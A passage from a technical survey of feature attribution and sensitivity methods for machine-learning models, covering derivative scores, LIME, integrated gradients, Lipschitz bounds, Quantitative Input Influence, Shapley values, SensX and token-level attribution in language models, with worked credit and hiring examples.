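The second test used real records of 30,000 credit card customers, with 23 features each and a note of whether the customer defaulted. Horel and colleagues trained a network on 25,000 of them and compared its global scores with those of LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). LIME makes many altered copies of an input, runs the network on each, and fits a simple model g to the outputs. In the notation of Schönhof, Werner and colleagues (2021), in *Feature Visualization within an Automated Design Assessment leveraging Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods*, it minimises

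Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g), with π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²).

The weight π(z) is largest for copies close to the original input x, and Ω(g) penalises complexity in g. If g is linear and the network is smooth, g's coefficients approach the network's derivatives at x as σ and the penalty shrink to zero. With a larger σ, the coefficients are average slopes over a wider neighbourhood.

The two methods shared four of their top five features, including the latest repayment status and the credit limit. Computing the derivatives for the 25,000 customers took 0.5 seconds, while LIME took 6 hours. LIME still needed less than a second per customer, so the difference matters little to a lender explaining one rejection. LIME has no global score of its own, so Horel and colleagues made one by counting how often it selected each feature. A decision tree and a logistic regression also gave similar rankings,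 but this is better evidence about which features predict default than about which ones the network uses.

Horel and colleagues then kept only the features that made up 90% of the total score, about 10 of the 23, and trained a new network on them. Over 30 runs, the average test error was 18.66% with all the features and 18.47% after the selection. The difference is about ten of the 5,000 test customers, and the selection may not have caused it, because the new network was also smaller and had no penalty on its weights. The result shows that a network can predict default about equally well without the discarded features. The original network may still have used them, since a retrained network can get the same information from correlated features.

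### Flat regions, units and rare steep slopes

In the simulation, the local score of X₁ at zero is 0% because the cosine is flat at its peak. Yet moving X₁ from 0 to 1 lowers Y by 0.46.

Even an accurate derivative may not be the explanation someone wants. Schönhof and colleagues object that sensitivity analysis identifies the pixels that would make a picture more or less like a class, but not what makes the picture belong to that class. Similarly, if a score is twice an applicant's income, its derivative with respect to income is 2 for everyone, including an applicant with no income, for whom income adds nothing to the score.

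Derivatives also depend on units. Suppose a credit score rises by 0.2 points for every extra $1,000 of income and by 1 point for every extra year in the job. If the model takes income in thousands of dollars, the derivatives are 0.2 and 1, and income makes up 17% of their sum. If the model takes income in dollars, the income derivative falls to 0.0002 and its share of the sum falls to 0.02%, although every applicant's score stays the same.

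Multiplying each derivative by the range of its feature removes the feature's units. If incomes run from 0 to $200,000 and time in the job from 0 to 30 years, the products are 40 and 30 points, so income ranks first. Multiplying by the standard deviation instead can reverse the ranking. If the standard deviation is $30,000 for income and 8 years for time in the job, the products are 6 and 8 points. The range is better for measuring how far a feature could move the score, and the standard deviation for measuring how far it usually does. A single very rich applicant can considerably widen the range of incomes.

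An average can also hide large derivatives that occur at only a few inputs. *Metric Tools for Sensitivity Analysis with Applications to Neural Networks* (Pizarroso, Alfaya and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with the function Y = X₁² + 2X₂ + 0.1·∛X₃ and 50,000 standard normal inputs. The derivative for X₃ averages only 0.08, while the derivative for X₂ is always 2. But the cube root is extremely steep near zero, so the derivative for X₃ exceeds 2 at about one input in 600, and the largest of the 50,000 values is typically around 40.

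As a remedy, they report a whole family of averages,

M_α = ((1/N) · Σᵢ |∂f(xⁱ)/∂xⱼ|^α)^(1/α).

M_α is the mean absolute derivative at α = 1 and the root mean square at α = 2, and it approaches the maximum absolute derivative as α grows. If a feature's derivative is constant, M_α is the same at every α. A sharp rise in M_α as α grows suggests that the slope is very steep at a few inputs. In a model of Californian house prices, latitude had a lower average sensitivity than longitude but a higher maximum. Pizarroso and colleagues acknowledge that a rising curve could come from either an interaction between features or a non-linear effect of one feature.

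A steep slope does not always mean a large effect either. As X₃ goes from −3 to 3, its term in the formula changes by only 0.29, while the term for X₂ changes by 12 over the same range. The averages hide a real spike, but it is so narrow that it hardly affects the output.

The choice of summary would matter more if a credit score fell by 0.5 as debt, measured on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.50 to 0.55, and was flat everywhere else. If debts are spread evenly, 5% of applicants have a derivative of −10 and the rest have a derivative of 0. The mean absolute derivative is 0.5, the same as for a feature that lowers the score steadily by 0.5 over its full range. The maximum absolute derivative distinguishes the two features, because it is 10 for debt and 0.5 for the other. But if nobody in the data has a debt between 0.50 and 0.55, all the derivatives are zero and no summary of them can reveal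 the drop.

### Averaging along a path

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, address flat regions by averaging derivatives between a reference input, called the baseline, and the input that needs explaining. Their method, integrated gradients, gives feature i the share

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + t(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dt,

where x is the input, x′ is the baseline, and t runs along the straight line between them. Consider f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 and is flat from x = 1 onwards. At x = 2 the derivative is 0. From a baseline of 0, the derivative is 1 along the first half of the line and 0 along the second, so its average is ½. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives a share of 1, exactly the difference between f(2) and f(0). In general the shares of all the features add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. Software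 approximates the integral with between 20 and 300 gradient computations. Units cancel, because the formula multiplies each derivative by a change in the feature.

The shares depend on the baseline. The toy credit network's score is 0.5·max(0, 2a − b) − max(0, b − a), where a is income and b is debt, so an applicant with a = 0.6 and b = 0.4 scores 0.4. With a baseline of no income and no debt, which scores 0, her income receives 0.6 and her debt −0.2. With a baseline of no income and the maximum debt, which scores −1, her income receives 0.77 and her debt +0.63. The share for debt changes sign because 0.4 is more than no debt but less than the maximum. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with a score near zero, such as a black image for an object classifier, but there is no equally obvious choice for a credit score.

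A feature can influence the output even when integrated gradients assign it a share of zero. Sundararajan and colleagues consider min(x₁, x₂) at the input (1, 3) with a baseline of (0, 0). Along the straight line from the baseline to the input, x₁ is always the smaller value, so it receives the whole change of 1 and x₂ receives nothing. Yet lowering x₂ alone from 3 to 0 would reduce the output from 1 to 0. Integrated gradients only divide up the change in output between the baseline and the input, so they don't measure a feature's sensitivity, which is how far that feature could change the output.

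### From gradient length to sensitivity

Completeness follows from a basic fact of calculus, which also connects derivatives to differential privacy. The difference between the outputs at two inputs x and y is the integral of the slope along the line between them:

f(y) − f(x) = ∫₀¹ ∇f(x + t(y − x)) · (y − x) dt,

where ∇f is the gradient. Integrated gradients split this integral among the features. One can instead put an upper limit on it. If the gradient is never longer than L, the difference is at most L times the distance between x and y. Latorre, Rolland and Cevher (2020), in *Lipschitz constant estimation of Neural Networks via sparse polynomial optimization*, prove that for a differentiable function on an open convex region, the largest gradient length (strictly, its least upper bound) is exactly the Lipschitz constant. Networks built from units like max(0, x) have kinks where no derivative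 exists. *NeuralDP Differentially private neural networks by design* (2021) gives the corresponding result for Lipschitz functions, which are differentiable almost everywhere.

The region has to be convex so that the line between any two inputs stays inside it. Suppose a feature may lie between 0 and 0.4 or between 0.6 and 1, and the output is 0 in the lower interval and 1 in the upper one. The derivative is zero at every permitted input, but the Lipschitz constant is 1/0.2 = 5. Columns that hold only 0 or 1 are an extreme case. Horel and colleagues consider their scores well suited to such columns because the network treats the columns as continuous, but the slope at 0 may poorly predict the effect of changing the value to 1.

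Multiplying the Lipschitz constant by the largest distance between neighbours gives a bound on sensitivity. For example, the mean of 1,000 ages between 0 and 100 has a derivative of 0.001 with respect to each age, but replacing one person can change an age by 100, so the global sensitivity is 0.1. A publisher who set the noise for ε = 1 using 0.001 as the sensitivity would provide ε = 100.

The way of measuring the gradient's length also has to match the way of measuring distance. If distance is the sum of the absolute changes in all the ages, the matching length is the largest single derivative, 0.001, and the bound of 0.1 is exact. With Euclidean distance, the gradient has length √1000 × 0.001 = 0.032 and the bound is 3.2, which is valid but 32 times too high because it also covers changes to all the ages at once.

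Müller and colleagues call the Lipschitz constant "equivalent" to the sensitivity. This is true if distance is the number of records that differ, because neighbours are then exactly 1 apart. It is not true in general for the gradient formula they give next, where distance is in the units of the data.

The same reasoning applies to a single feature. If feature i can take any value in an interval of length Rᵢ, whatever the other features are, then

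GSᵢ ≤ Rᵢ · max |∂f/∂xᵢ|.

Multiplying the steepest slope over the whole region by the feature's range therefore gives an upper limit on global feature sensitivity. In the toy credit network, the steepest slopes are 2 for income and 1.5 for debt, while the actual global sensitivities are 1.5 and 1. An average derivative does not guarantee an upper limit, and neither does the largest derivative in a sample of applicants, because the slope may be steeper somewhere between the sampled points.

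Differential privacy can be stated as a limit on a derivative. *Optimality of the Laplace Mechanism in Differential Privacy* (2015) considers private data u that vary continuously and a randomised answer y with density g(u, y). Its version of privacy limits how fast the probabilities of the published answers change with the data, by requiring the gradient of log g with respect to u to have length at most ε for all u and y.

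### Derivatives in language models

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each by a vector with hundreds or thousands of components. An attribution method must combine the derivatives for these components into one score per token. Plain saliency uses the size of the gradient, while input × gradient multiplies each derivative by the corresponding component of the vector before combining the results.

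*Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) scores a token by the largest first-order effect that a small change of fixed length in its vector could have on a chosen aspect of the prediction. One version measures the effect on the logit of a particular next token. Another, Fisher Scope, measures the effect on the probabilities of all possible next tokens. The usual measure of the difference between two probability distributions, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when nothing has changed and never negative, so its first derivative there is always zero, as with the cosine. Fisher Scope therefore uses the curvature, which it computes from the model's probabilities and first derivatives, and still takes only one backward pass.

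Liu and colleagues tested their scores on six models with 1 to 4 billion parameters. They set the vectors of the highest-scoring 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens to zero and measured how far the log-probability of the correct next token fell. When the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 predicted the last word of a passage, the combined drop was 0.23 for random tokens, 0.69 for integrated gradients, 1.12 for input × gradient and 1.17 for Fisher Scope. Across two tasks and six models, the best of the new scores significantly beat the best older method in 10 of 12 comparisons. Integrated gradients won one, on translation with Gemma 3. All the gradient methods did far better than chance, but the new scores were often only slightly better than input × gradient.

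Other tests are less favourable. For seven models on four English datasets, Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, kept the 20% of tokens with the highest scores, deleted the rest, and checked whether the prediction survived better than with random sets of the same size. Gradient scores did worse than random tokens more often than not in 14 of the 28 combinations of model and dataset, compared with 4 of 28 for scores based on attention, the weights with which a model combines information from different tokens. In the failures, the gradient tended to favour function words at the start of a sentence, such as "a". But gradients also had the highest win rate, 97.2%, with Llama 3.1 on a task about whether one sentence follows from another.

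High-scoring tokens can be necessary for a prediction, so that erasing them ruins it, without being sufficient to produce it alone. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, tested for both properties while keeping the same expected number of words for every method. An earlier version of the test had rated random scores above integrated gradients, but it had kept about 80 words of a film review for random scores and only 18 for integrated gradients. With equal expected numbers, saliency, input × gradient and integrated gradients all beat random scores, on average, at finding words that preserve the prediction, though mainly when more than half the words remained. They also beat random scores at finding words whose removal changes the prediction, but only on one of the two models.

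The results are probably mixed partly because words are discrete, so moving a token's vector a short distance usually gives a vector that stands for no token. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) similarly argues that local sensitivity does not match the size of the changes people have in mind. It also requires that a model be trained on the altered inputs that define an attribution. In an ordinary language model, integrated gradients with an all-zero baseline and tests that set vectors to zero both fail this requirement.

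Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, add second derivatives, which measure curvature, and the effect of masking each token. Curvature would reveal the influence of X₁ at the peak of the cosine, but it helps less on a plateau. Pramanik and colleagues give the example of log(1 + e^z), which is nearly flat when z is very negative, but at z = −10 its first and second derivatives are both about 0.00005. They report that HETA locates the evidence for an answer better than every other method they compared, while integrated gradients score below zero. The size of HETA's lead is hard to interpret because its scores range from 4.25 to 5.10, and the maximum under their definition of the test is 1.

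Derivatives can also describe a model's internal activity. *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (2025) uses a modified set of derivatives to rewrite the model's computation on one input as an almost exactly equivalent linear map. This map accounts for the output on that input, but it can differ for another text.

In 2026, researchers at Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It uses the derivatives of a model's final internal state with respect to an earlier one, averaged over positions in the text and over 1,000 prompts. Applying this average to an internal state gives a list of words that the state generally makes the model more likely to say, now or later. The method averages over prompts because the derivatives for a single prompt mix this general tendency with the particular use of a concept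 in that prompt.

The average keeps the signs of the derivatives, so an effect of +1 in half the prompts and −1 in the other half averages to zero, whereas the root mean square would be 1. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian and colleagues, 2026) shows that the lens favours effects that are large, persist across later positions and stay consistent across contexts. It also reports that, in four open models, the average need not resemble the derivatives for any individual prompt. According to *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026), a few pairs of positions account for most of the total size of the derivatives within a layer, so a small part of the text can dominate the average. A concept that strongly affects one answer may therefore be missing from the lens's list if its effect differs elsewhere.

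## Replacing inputs singly and together

Computing derivatives requires access to a network's internals. An analyst who can only run a model can instead replace a feature's value and see how the output changes. This also works for a model that returns only a label. However, the result depends on the replacement value, and replacing features one at a time can miss interactions between them.

### Quantitative Input Influence

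Datta, Sen and Zick (2016), in *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence*, take the replacement values from the population the model is used on. They designed their measure, Quantitative Input Influence (QII), for reports in which a lender or a police force could explain its automated decisions. Computing it requires only a dataset of people and the ability to run the model on any input.

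The analyst starts by choosing a quantity of interest Q, a number that describes the model's behaviour. Q could be the decision about one person, the approval rate of a group, or the gap between the approval rates of two groups. The analyst computes Q on the original inputs, replaces feature i with values drawn at random from the population, independently of the other features, and computes Q again. The influence of feature i is the difference,

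ι(i) = Q(X) − Q(X₋ᵢUᵢ),

where X is the original input and X₋ᵢUᵢ is the same input with the random value Uᵢ in place of feature i.

Datta and colleagues illustrate this with a moving company whose hiring model receives each applicant's gender and ability to lift heavy weights. The model approves 20% of the women. Replacing each woman's gender with a random value doesn't change this rate, but replacing her lifting ability with a random value raises women's hiring by 20%. The model therefore uses lifting ability and not gender, although its decisions correlate with both. This difference matters in US discrimination law because an employer may be able to defend a lifting requirement as a business necessity.

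QII averages over random replacements, while feature sensitivity takes the maximum over permitted changes. In the earlier lending example, the model computes the score max(0, 2x₁ + x₂ − 2) + 0.5x₃ from income, savings and tenure, and the lender approves scores of 0.6 or more. If only her income changes, the applicant with x = (0.4, 0.6, 0.5) needs an income of at least 0.875 to be approved. If incomes are spread evenly between 0 and 1, one random draw in eight is high enough, so the influence of income on her approval is 0 − 1/8 = −1/8. The minus sign means that her own income makes approval less likely than a random income would. The label sensitivity of income is 1, because a high enough income changes the decision. For the score itself, the largest possible change is 0.6, but a random income raises it by only 0.09 on average.

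The average also depends on the population. If only 1% of applicants had an income above 0.875, the influence of income on this applicant's approval would shrink to −0.01, while its label sensitivity would still be 1. QII therefore cannot replace a worst-case limit, but it does keep one extremely rare value from determining how important a feature looks.

Positive and negative effects can cancel in an average. Suppose that randomly replacing a feature would change the decision from approval to rejection for 10% of applicants and from rejection to approval for another 10%. The approval rate stays the same, so the feature's influence on that rate is 0, even though a fifth of the decisions change. To detect such effects, Datta and colleagues also compute the probability that a random replacement changes the decision a person received. In the example, this probability averages 0.2 over all applicants.

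Random sampling can estimate these averages with little computation. With 37,000 draws, the probability of an error larger than 0.01 is below 5%, regardless of the dataset's size. Datta and colleagues also proved bounds on how much one person's record can change these measures, so that publishers can release them with differential privacy.

### The income and arrests data

Datta and colleagues tested QII on two public datasets. The "adult" data come from the US census and cover more than 30,000 people. The models used features such as age, education, occupation and marital status to predict whether a person earns over $50,000 a year. The "arrests" data come from a survey of Americans born between 1980 and 1984, and the models used birth year, gender, race, region, and history of smoking and drug use to predict whether a person had ever been arrested. Both models were hypothetical examples.

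For each dataset, the researchers trained four types of classifier, once with gender among the inputs and once without. They then measured how strongly gender correlated with the predictions and how much it influenced them.

| Classifier and data | Correlation, with gender → without | Influence, with gender → without |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, adult | 0.218 → 0.215 | 0.036 → 0 |
| Support vector machine, adult | 0.220 → 0.218 | 0.044 → 0 |
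| Decision tree, adult | 0.213 → 0.215 | 0.023 → 0 |
| Random forest, adult | 0.218 → 0.215 | 0.012 → 0 |
| Logistic regression, arrests | 0.265 → 0.253 | 0.135 → 0 |
| Support vector machine, arrests | 0.247 → 0.260 | 0.149 → 0 |
| Decision tree, arrests | 0.262 → 0.257 | 0.116 → 0 |
| Random forest, arrests | 0.262 → 0.259 | 0.109 → 0 |

The zeros follow from the definition, since a model cannot respond to a feature it does not receive. In the experiments, removing gender barely changes the correlation, which even rises in two of the eight cases. Other features carry information about gender, so the predictions remain associated with it.

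An influence of zero therefore does not show that a model treats men and women alike. To find out which features cause a difference between groups, Datta and colleagues used the gap in positive predictions as the quantity of interest. In the adult data, randomly replacing marital status narrowed the gap between men and women by 0.09, while randomly replacing sex narrowed it by 0.07. In the arrests data, replacing drug history widened the gap between racial groups by 0.08, so the model's use of drug history made its predictions more equal even though drug history correlates with race.

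Another experiment had a known correct answer. The researchers gave people random ZIP codes, declared some codes discriminatory, and assigned a negative outcome to every member of a protected group who lived in them. As the share of discriminatory codes grew, the influence of gender in the adult data rose almost in proportion, and the influence of marital status fell. This is better evidence for QII than the zeros in the table, because QII could have failed to track the growing discrimination.

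QII measures how much the output changes, whether or not the change makes the prediction worse. Permutation importance, an older method, also shuffles a feature's values, but measures how much accuracy the model loses. If a model reacts strongly to a feature unrelated to the correct answer, QII shows a large influence, even though shuffling the feature may not reduce accuracy. *Rule of Thumb* (2026) similarly distinguishes scores based on the output's sensitivity from scores based on how well features predict, and introduces a method of the second kind for explaining single predictions.

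### When no single feature matters

Datta and colleagues also computed the influence of each feature on individual predictions for 19,537 people in the adult data. For more than half of them, every feature had an influence of zero. Taking the maximum over replacements would not have changed this, because the maximum is also zero when no replacement value changes the label.

They explain this result with a classifier that returns 1 for people who are old and have a high income, and 0 for everyone else. If a young person with a low income changes only her age or only her income, she still fails the other condition, so the classifier still returns 0. Each feature therefore has zero influence on her result, even though the classifier uses only these two features.

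The remedy is to replace sets of features. The influence of a set S is

ι(S) = Q(X) − Q(X₋ₛUₛ),

where Uₛ holds values for all the features in S, taken together from one random person. Suppose that half the population is old, half has a high income, and the two are independent. If the analyst replaces both of the young person's features, she becomes old with a high income a quarter of the time. The joint influence is therefore 0 − 1/4 = −1/4. The whole effect is an interaction, since neither feature has an effect alone.

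The Shapley value divides such a joint effect among the features. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 as a way of sharing the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players. Applied to QII, it imagines replacing the features one after another in a random order. A feature's contribution is the change in joint influence when its turn comes, and its Shapley value is the average contribution over all possible orders:

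φᵢ = (1/n!) · Σ [ι(P ∪ {i}) − ι(P)],

where n is the number of features, the sum runs over all n! orders, and P is the set of features that come before i in each order. For the young person there are two orders:

- If age comes first, it contributes 0, and income then contributes −1/4.
- If income comes first, it contributes 0, and age then contributes −1/4.

Each feature therefore has a Shapley value of (0 − 1/4)/2 = −1/8, and the two values add up to the joint influence of −1/4.

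The values add up to the joint influence of all the features. Features with the same effect in every combination get equal values, and a feature that never has an effect gets zero. Shapley proved that only his formula has these three properties and additivity, meaning that the values for the sum of two games are the sums of the values for each game. Datta and colleagues find additivity hard to justify for QII. They rely instead on a later proof that replaces additivity and the zero-value rule with the condition that a feature's value must not fall if its contribution rises in every combination.

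The adult data has 13 features, which form 8,192 possible sets, so Datta and colleagues estimate Shapley values from random samples. This took less than ten seconds for three of their classifiers, but 42 minutes for the support vector machine, which is slow to run.

One report concerns a 23-year-old man from Vietnam whom the model put in the low-income group despite capital gains of over $14,000. Only 2.1% of people with gains above $10,000 have low incomes, so he might have suspected that his ethnicity or country of origin was the reason. The Shapley values pointed to his marital status, relationship entry and education. Another report concerns a Black man whom the arrests model flagged although he had no history of smoking or drug use. His race, birth year and gender had the most influence on that result.

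Shapley values do not show whether changing a feature alone would change the prediction. Suppose a different model gives 1/4 point each for being old and for having a high income. For the young person with a low income, randomly replacing either feature raises the expected score by 1/8, and replacing both raises it by 1/4. Her Shapley values are again −1/8 each. But a higher income alone would raise her score under this model and leave it unchanged under the original classifier.

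The difference is visible only when interactions are reported separately. *The many Shapley values for explainable artificial intelligence* (Borgonovo, Plischke and Rabitti, 2024) splits the change in output from a reference case to another case into main effects, which are the effects of changing each feature alone, and interaction effects. When all three features of the lender's applicant move to 1, the main effects are 0.6 for income, 0 for savings and 0.25 for tenure, and the interaction between income and savings is 0.4. The Shapley value divides each interaction equally among the features involved, giving 0.8 to income, 0.2 to savings and 0.25 to tenure.

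Sobol indices, from the statistical study of simulations, separate the same kinds of effect by dividing up the variance of the output. Across the whole population, the output of the old-and-high-income classifier has a variance of 3/16. Age alone accounts for a third of this, income alone for another third, and their interaction for the rest. Fel, Cadène and colleagues use these indices to capture interactions between regions of an image in *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis*.

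### Impossible combinations

Replacing inputs independently can create people who could not exist. In the adult data, a random draw could produce a husband who has never married, or someone whose education is labeled "preschool" but whose years of schooling match a doctorate. Tan (2025), in *Evaluating Sensitivity Consistency of Explanations*, lists flaws that affect almost all explanation methods, including changes that move inputs outside the data distribution.

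The objection is that a model's output on such inputs may have no bearing on how it treats real people. For example, suppose that half of all applicants are young with short job tenure, a quarter are old with short tenure, and a quarter are old with long tenure, so nobody is young with long tenure. One network approves everyone with long tenure, while another approves only old people with long tenure. The two networks make the same decision about every possible applicant. But for a young applicant, a randomly drawn tenure is long a quarter of the time, so tenure has an influence of −1/4 on the first network's decision and 0 on the second's.

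Datta and colleagues deliberately break the correlations between features because they want to know which features the model uses. The alternative keeps the correlations by averaging over people who share the known features. Suppose half of the applicants are women, and the moving company's model hires exactly those who can lift the weights, which is 20% of the women and 60% of the men, or 40% overall. For a woman who can lift the weights, Shapley values based on such averages give 0.7 to lifting ability and −0.1 to gender. Gender gets a negative value even though the model never uses it, because knowing only that she is a woman lowers her expected chance of being hired from 40% to 20%. With independent replacement, lifting ability gets 0.6 and gender gets 0.

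Both approaches explain why this applicant's chance of being hired is 0.6 above the average. According to Borgonovo and colleagues, the two approaches give the same values when the features are independent. *GRANITE* (2026) sorts explanations by whether they use the first approach, the second or replacement by a fixed baseline, and by whether they count interactions fully, partly or not at all.

The reply to the objection is convincing for an auditor who wants to know whether a model uses gender. In the tenure example, independent replacement also correctly reveals that the two networks use tenure differently. It is less helpful to the young applicant, who cannot have the long tenure that would lead one of the networks to approve her. To explain what she could change, the lender would have to restrict the replacements to combinations of features that can occur. One safe choice is to replace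 all her features with those of a real person. Datta and colleagues suggest drawing the replacement values from person B to explain why the model treated person A differently, but replacing only some of the features could still produce an impossible combination.

### SensX

SensX, a method for models with very many features, limits how far each feature may change. The preprint *Sensitivity Based Model Agnostic Scalable Explanations of Deep Learning* (Aggarwal, Cogan and Periwal, 2025) sets out the algorithm. Changes must start from the input being explained, be large enough to affect the output, and make sense in context, which rules out a negative level of gene activity, for example.

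The algorithm has three stages:

1. **Set the limits.** Each feature gets a lower and an upper limit, by default its smallest and largest values in the training data. A factor δ between 0 and 1 determines what fraction of this range the feature may move from its present value. At δ = 0 nothing can move, and at δ = 1 every feature can take any value within its limits.
2. **Choose δ.** For each of 50 values of δ from 0.02 to 1, the program draws 1,000 random inputs from the permitted region and takes the median output. It selects the value beyond which the median levels off, with a default tolerance of 10% of the output's range.
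3. **Walk through the region.** The program picks a random endpoint in the region and moves the features from their present values to those of the endpoint, one at a time and in random order. At each step, it divides the absolute change in the output by the absolute change in the feature. A feature's score is the average of these ratios over many walks.

On a walk to (1, 1, 1) for the lender's applicant, the ratios for income and savings depend on which changes first. If income changes first, the ratios are 0.6/0.6 = 1 for income and 0.4/0.4 = 1 for savings. If savings change first, the ratios are 0 for savings and 1/0.6 = 1.67 for income. The ratio for tenure is 0.5 in either case. Averaged over the orders, the ratios are 1.33 for income, 0.5 for savings and 0.5 for tenure. SensX therefore gives savings a nonzero average, although changing savings alone has no effect on this applicant's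 score.

SensX uses random orders like those of the Shapley value, but it divides each change in the output by the size of the step and ignores the sign. Its scores therefore do not add up to a change in the output or show its direction, and they depend on the features' units, as derivatives do. SensX adapts a method that Max Morris published in 1991 for studying computer simulations. Morris's walks could start anywhere, whereas SensX always starts at the input being explained.

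The preprint compares SensX with SHAP on four artificial datasets with ten features each. The relevant features are known from the rules that generated the labels. In the hardest dataset, the tenth feature determines whether the label depends on features 1 to 4 or on features 5 to 8. Aggarwal and colleagues measured accuracy by counting how often the highest-ranked features were all relevant. SensX's median accuracy was up to 52% higher than SHAP's, and SensX ran 21 to 158 times faster. Aggarwal and colleagues chose the best of seven settings for SensX and the best of three for SHAP, which may have favoured SensX slightly. The test also assumes that the networks had learned the rules behind the labels.

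SensX can also handle much larger inputs. One network that recognises smiles took photographs with 150,528 features, one for each colour channel of each pixel. SHAP would have needed at least 33 terabytes of memory to explain one image, while SensX used at most 10 gigabytes and took up to seven minutes per walk. SensX gave its highest scores to features around the mouth. In one photograph, randomly changing the top 1,514 features, about 1% of the total, lowered the network's confidence that the person was smiling from 99% to below 50%. For a network that recognises eyeglasses, the same test required changing 38,579 features.

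The scores also formed a grid of squares matching the 16-by-16-pixel patches into which the network divides an image. This suggests that the network gives extra weight to the edges and centres of its patches, a bias that an explanation based on larger image regions could have missed.

Aggarwal, Cogan and Periwal (2026) report further tests of the method in *SensX*, where it no longer needs access to the training data. On an artificial benchmark where the relevant features vary from input to input, its two highest-ranked features were correct 95% of the time, compared with 58% for the best variant of integrated gradients or KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP. They also applied SensX to a system that chains several models together to analyse tissue images, and found that the system relied on grid patterns left by the preparation of the images. Neither of the other methods was suitable for this system.

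SensX can still produce impossible combinations. It keeps every pixel within its own limits but changes the pixels independently, so the altered photographs contain random noise that no camera would produce. Aggarwal and colleagues, much like Datta and colleagues, defend this by saying that they want to discover which relations between features the model has learned, and so avoid assuming any in advance. However, changing the top features and measuring the fall in confidence is a fairly easy test for SensX to pass, because it used the same kind of noise to find those features.

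### Interactions among the words of a prompt

In text, replacing one feature usually means deleting a word or covering it with a neutral mask. Many language models are available only through an online service that doesn't provide derivatives, so this kind of test is the main option. Removing one word or sentence at a time can miss joint effects. *RoPE-LIME* (2026), which adapts LIME to language models, reports more informative scores than such leave-one-out tests for both sentences and words.

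Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, measure the joint effects directly. They give the example of "green hand", an idiom for a beginner, whose meaning depends on both words. The interaction of a set of words S is

I(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S|−|S′|) · v(S′),

where the sum runs over all subsets S′ of S, and |S| is the number of words in S. The output v(S′) is the log-odds of the correct answer when the model sees only the words in S′ and masks cover the others. Suppose v is 0 when masks cover both words, 0.2 with "green" alone, 0.1 with "hand" alone and 2 with both. The interaction is then 2 − 0.2 − 0.1 + 0 = 1.7.

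The interactions add up to the model's output for every possible masking of the prompt. This is true of any function, because there are as many interactions as masked prompts. The more informative result is that most interactions are close to zero. Qin and colleagues reproduced the outputs with little error using only the largest 3% to 5%.

Computing every interaction soon becomes impossible as prompts get longer, since a prompt of only 20 words has over a million subsets. *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* (Butler, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes two methods, SPEX and ProxySPEX, that use the fact that few interactions matter to avoid testing every subset.

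Qin and colleagues used interactions to study how trivial changes in a prompt, such as writing "ANSWERS" instead of "Answers" above a list of options, affect 50 open language models. For one question about which animal does not lay eggs, the interaction between "lay" and "eggs" barely changed, from 0.62 to 0.61, but the interaction among "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" fell from 0.52 to −0.06. When a formatting change altered a model's answer, about half of the large interactions changed sign, and at most 7% kept both their sign and roughly their size. Even when the answer stayed the same, most of the large interactions changed sign, more than doubled or fell by more than half.

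Larger models, models with instruction training, and prompts that included worked examples all produced more stable interactions. The improvement came mainly from interactions among only a few words, which were already the most stable.

Some of the instability among larger groups may come from how interactions are calculated. Calculating an interaction among eight words involves adding and subtracting 256 outputs. If a formatting change shifted each output by a small, independent random amount, the interaction would typically shift by 16 times as much. Qin and colleagues interpret the changes as instability in the models' internal logic, but random shifts could produce a similar pattern. Either way, an explanation that lists the interactions in one prompt may not hold for the same question in a slightly different format, even if the model gives the same answer.

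## Proving a limit on what one input can do

Testing random replacement values can reveal a large change in a model's output, but it cannot rule out a larger one at an untested input. Wu and colleagues demonstrated this with Anchors, a method that selects segments of an image and uses sampling to check that they are almost enough to determine the prediction. They took 100 Anchors explanations of handwritten digits and overlaid the selected segments, in their original positions, on other images. The prediction never changed for 85 of the 100 explanations when each was tested on 10 other images, but for only 37 when each was tested on 1,000.

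Ruling out a larger change requires a proof that covers every permitted input. Such proofs range from quick calculations that give loose limits to exact calculations that can take hours.

### Multiplying slopes

A feature's global sensitivity is at most the output's steepest slope with respect to that feature, multiplied by the feature's range. The network's weights give a quick upper limit on that slope. The activation function max(0, z) has a slope of 0 or 1, so using 1 everywhere covers the worst case. Multiplying the absolute weights along each path from the feature to the output and adding the products then gives the limit.

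For the lender's model, f(x) = max(0, 2x₁ + x₂ − 2) + 0.5x₃, this gives 2 for income, 1 for savings and 0.5 for tenure. Each feature has a range of 1, so these are also upper limits on the global sensitivities, whose true values are 1, 1 and 0.5. The limit for income is twice the true value because the calculation assumes a slope of 2 over the whole range of incomes, but even with savings of 1, the slope is 2 only over the upper half.

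Combining layers in this way gives looser and looser limits, as Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018) report in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*. If each layer's limit were 1.5 times too high, the product over ten layers would be about 58 times too high.

Some functions have no limit until the analyst restricts the inputs. In *Sensitivity analysis in differentially private machine learning using hybrid automatic differentiation*, Ziller, Usynin and colleagues (2021) give the example of a person's age times weight divided by height squared, which becomes infinitely steep as height approaches zero. Reasonable bounds on the three inputs make the steepest slope finite, but they warn that its exact value may be very hard to find for complex functions.

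### Passing intervals through the network

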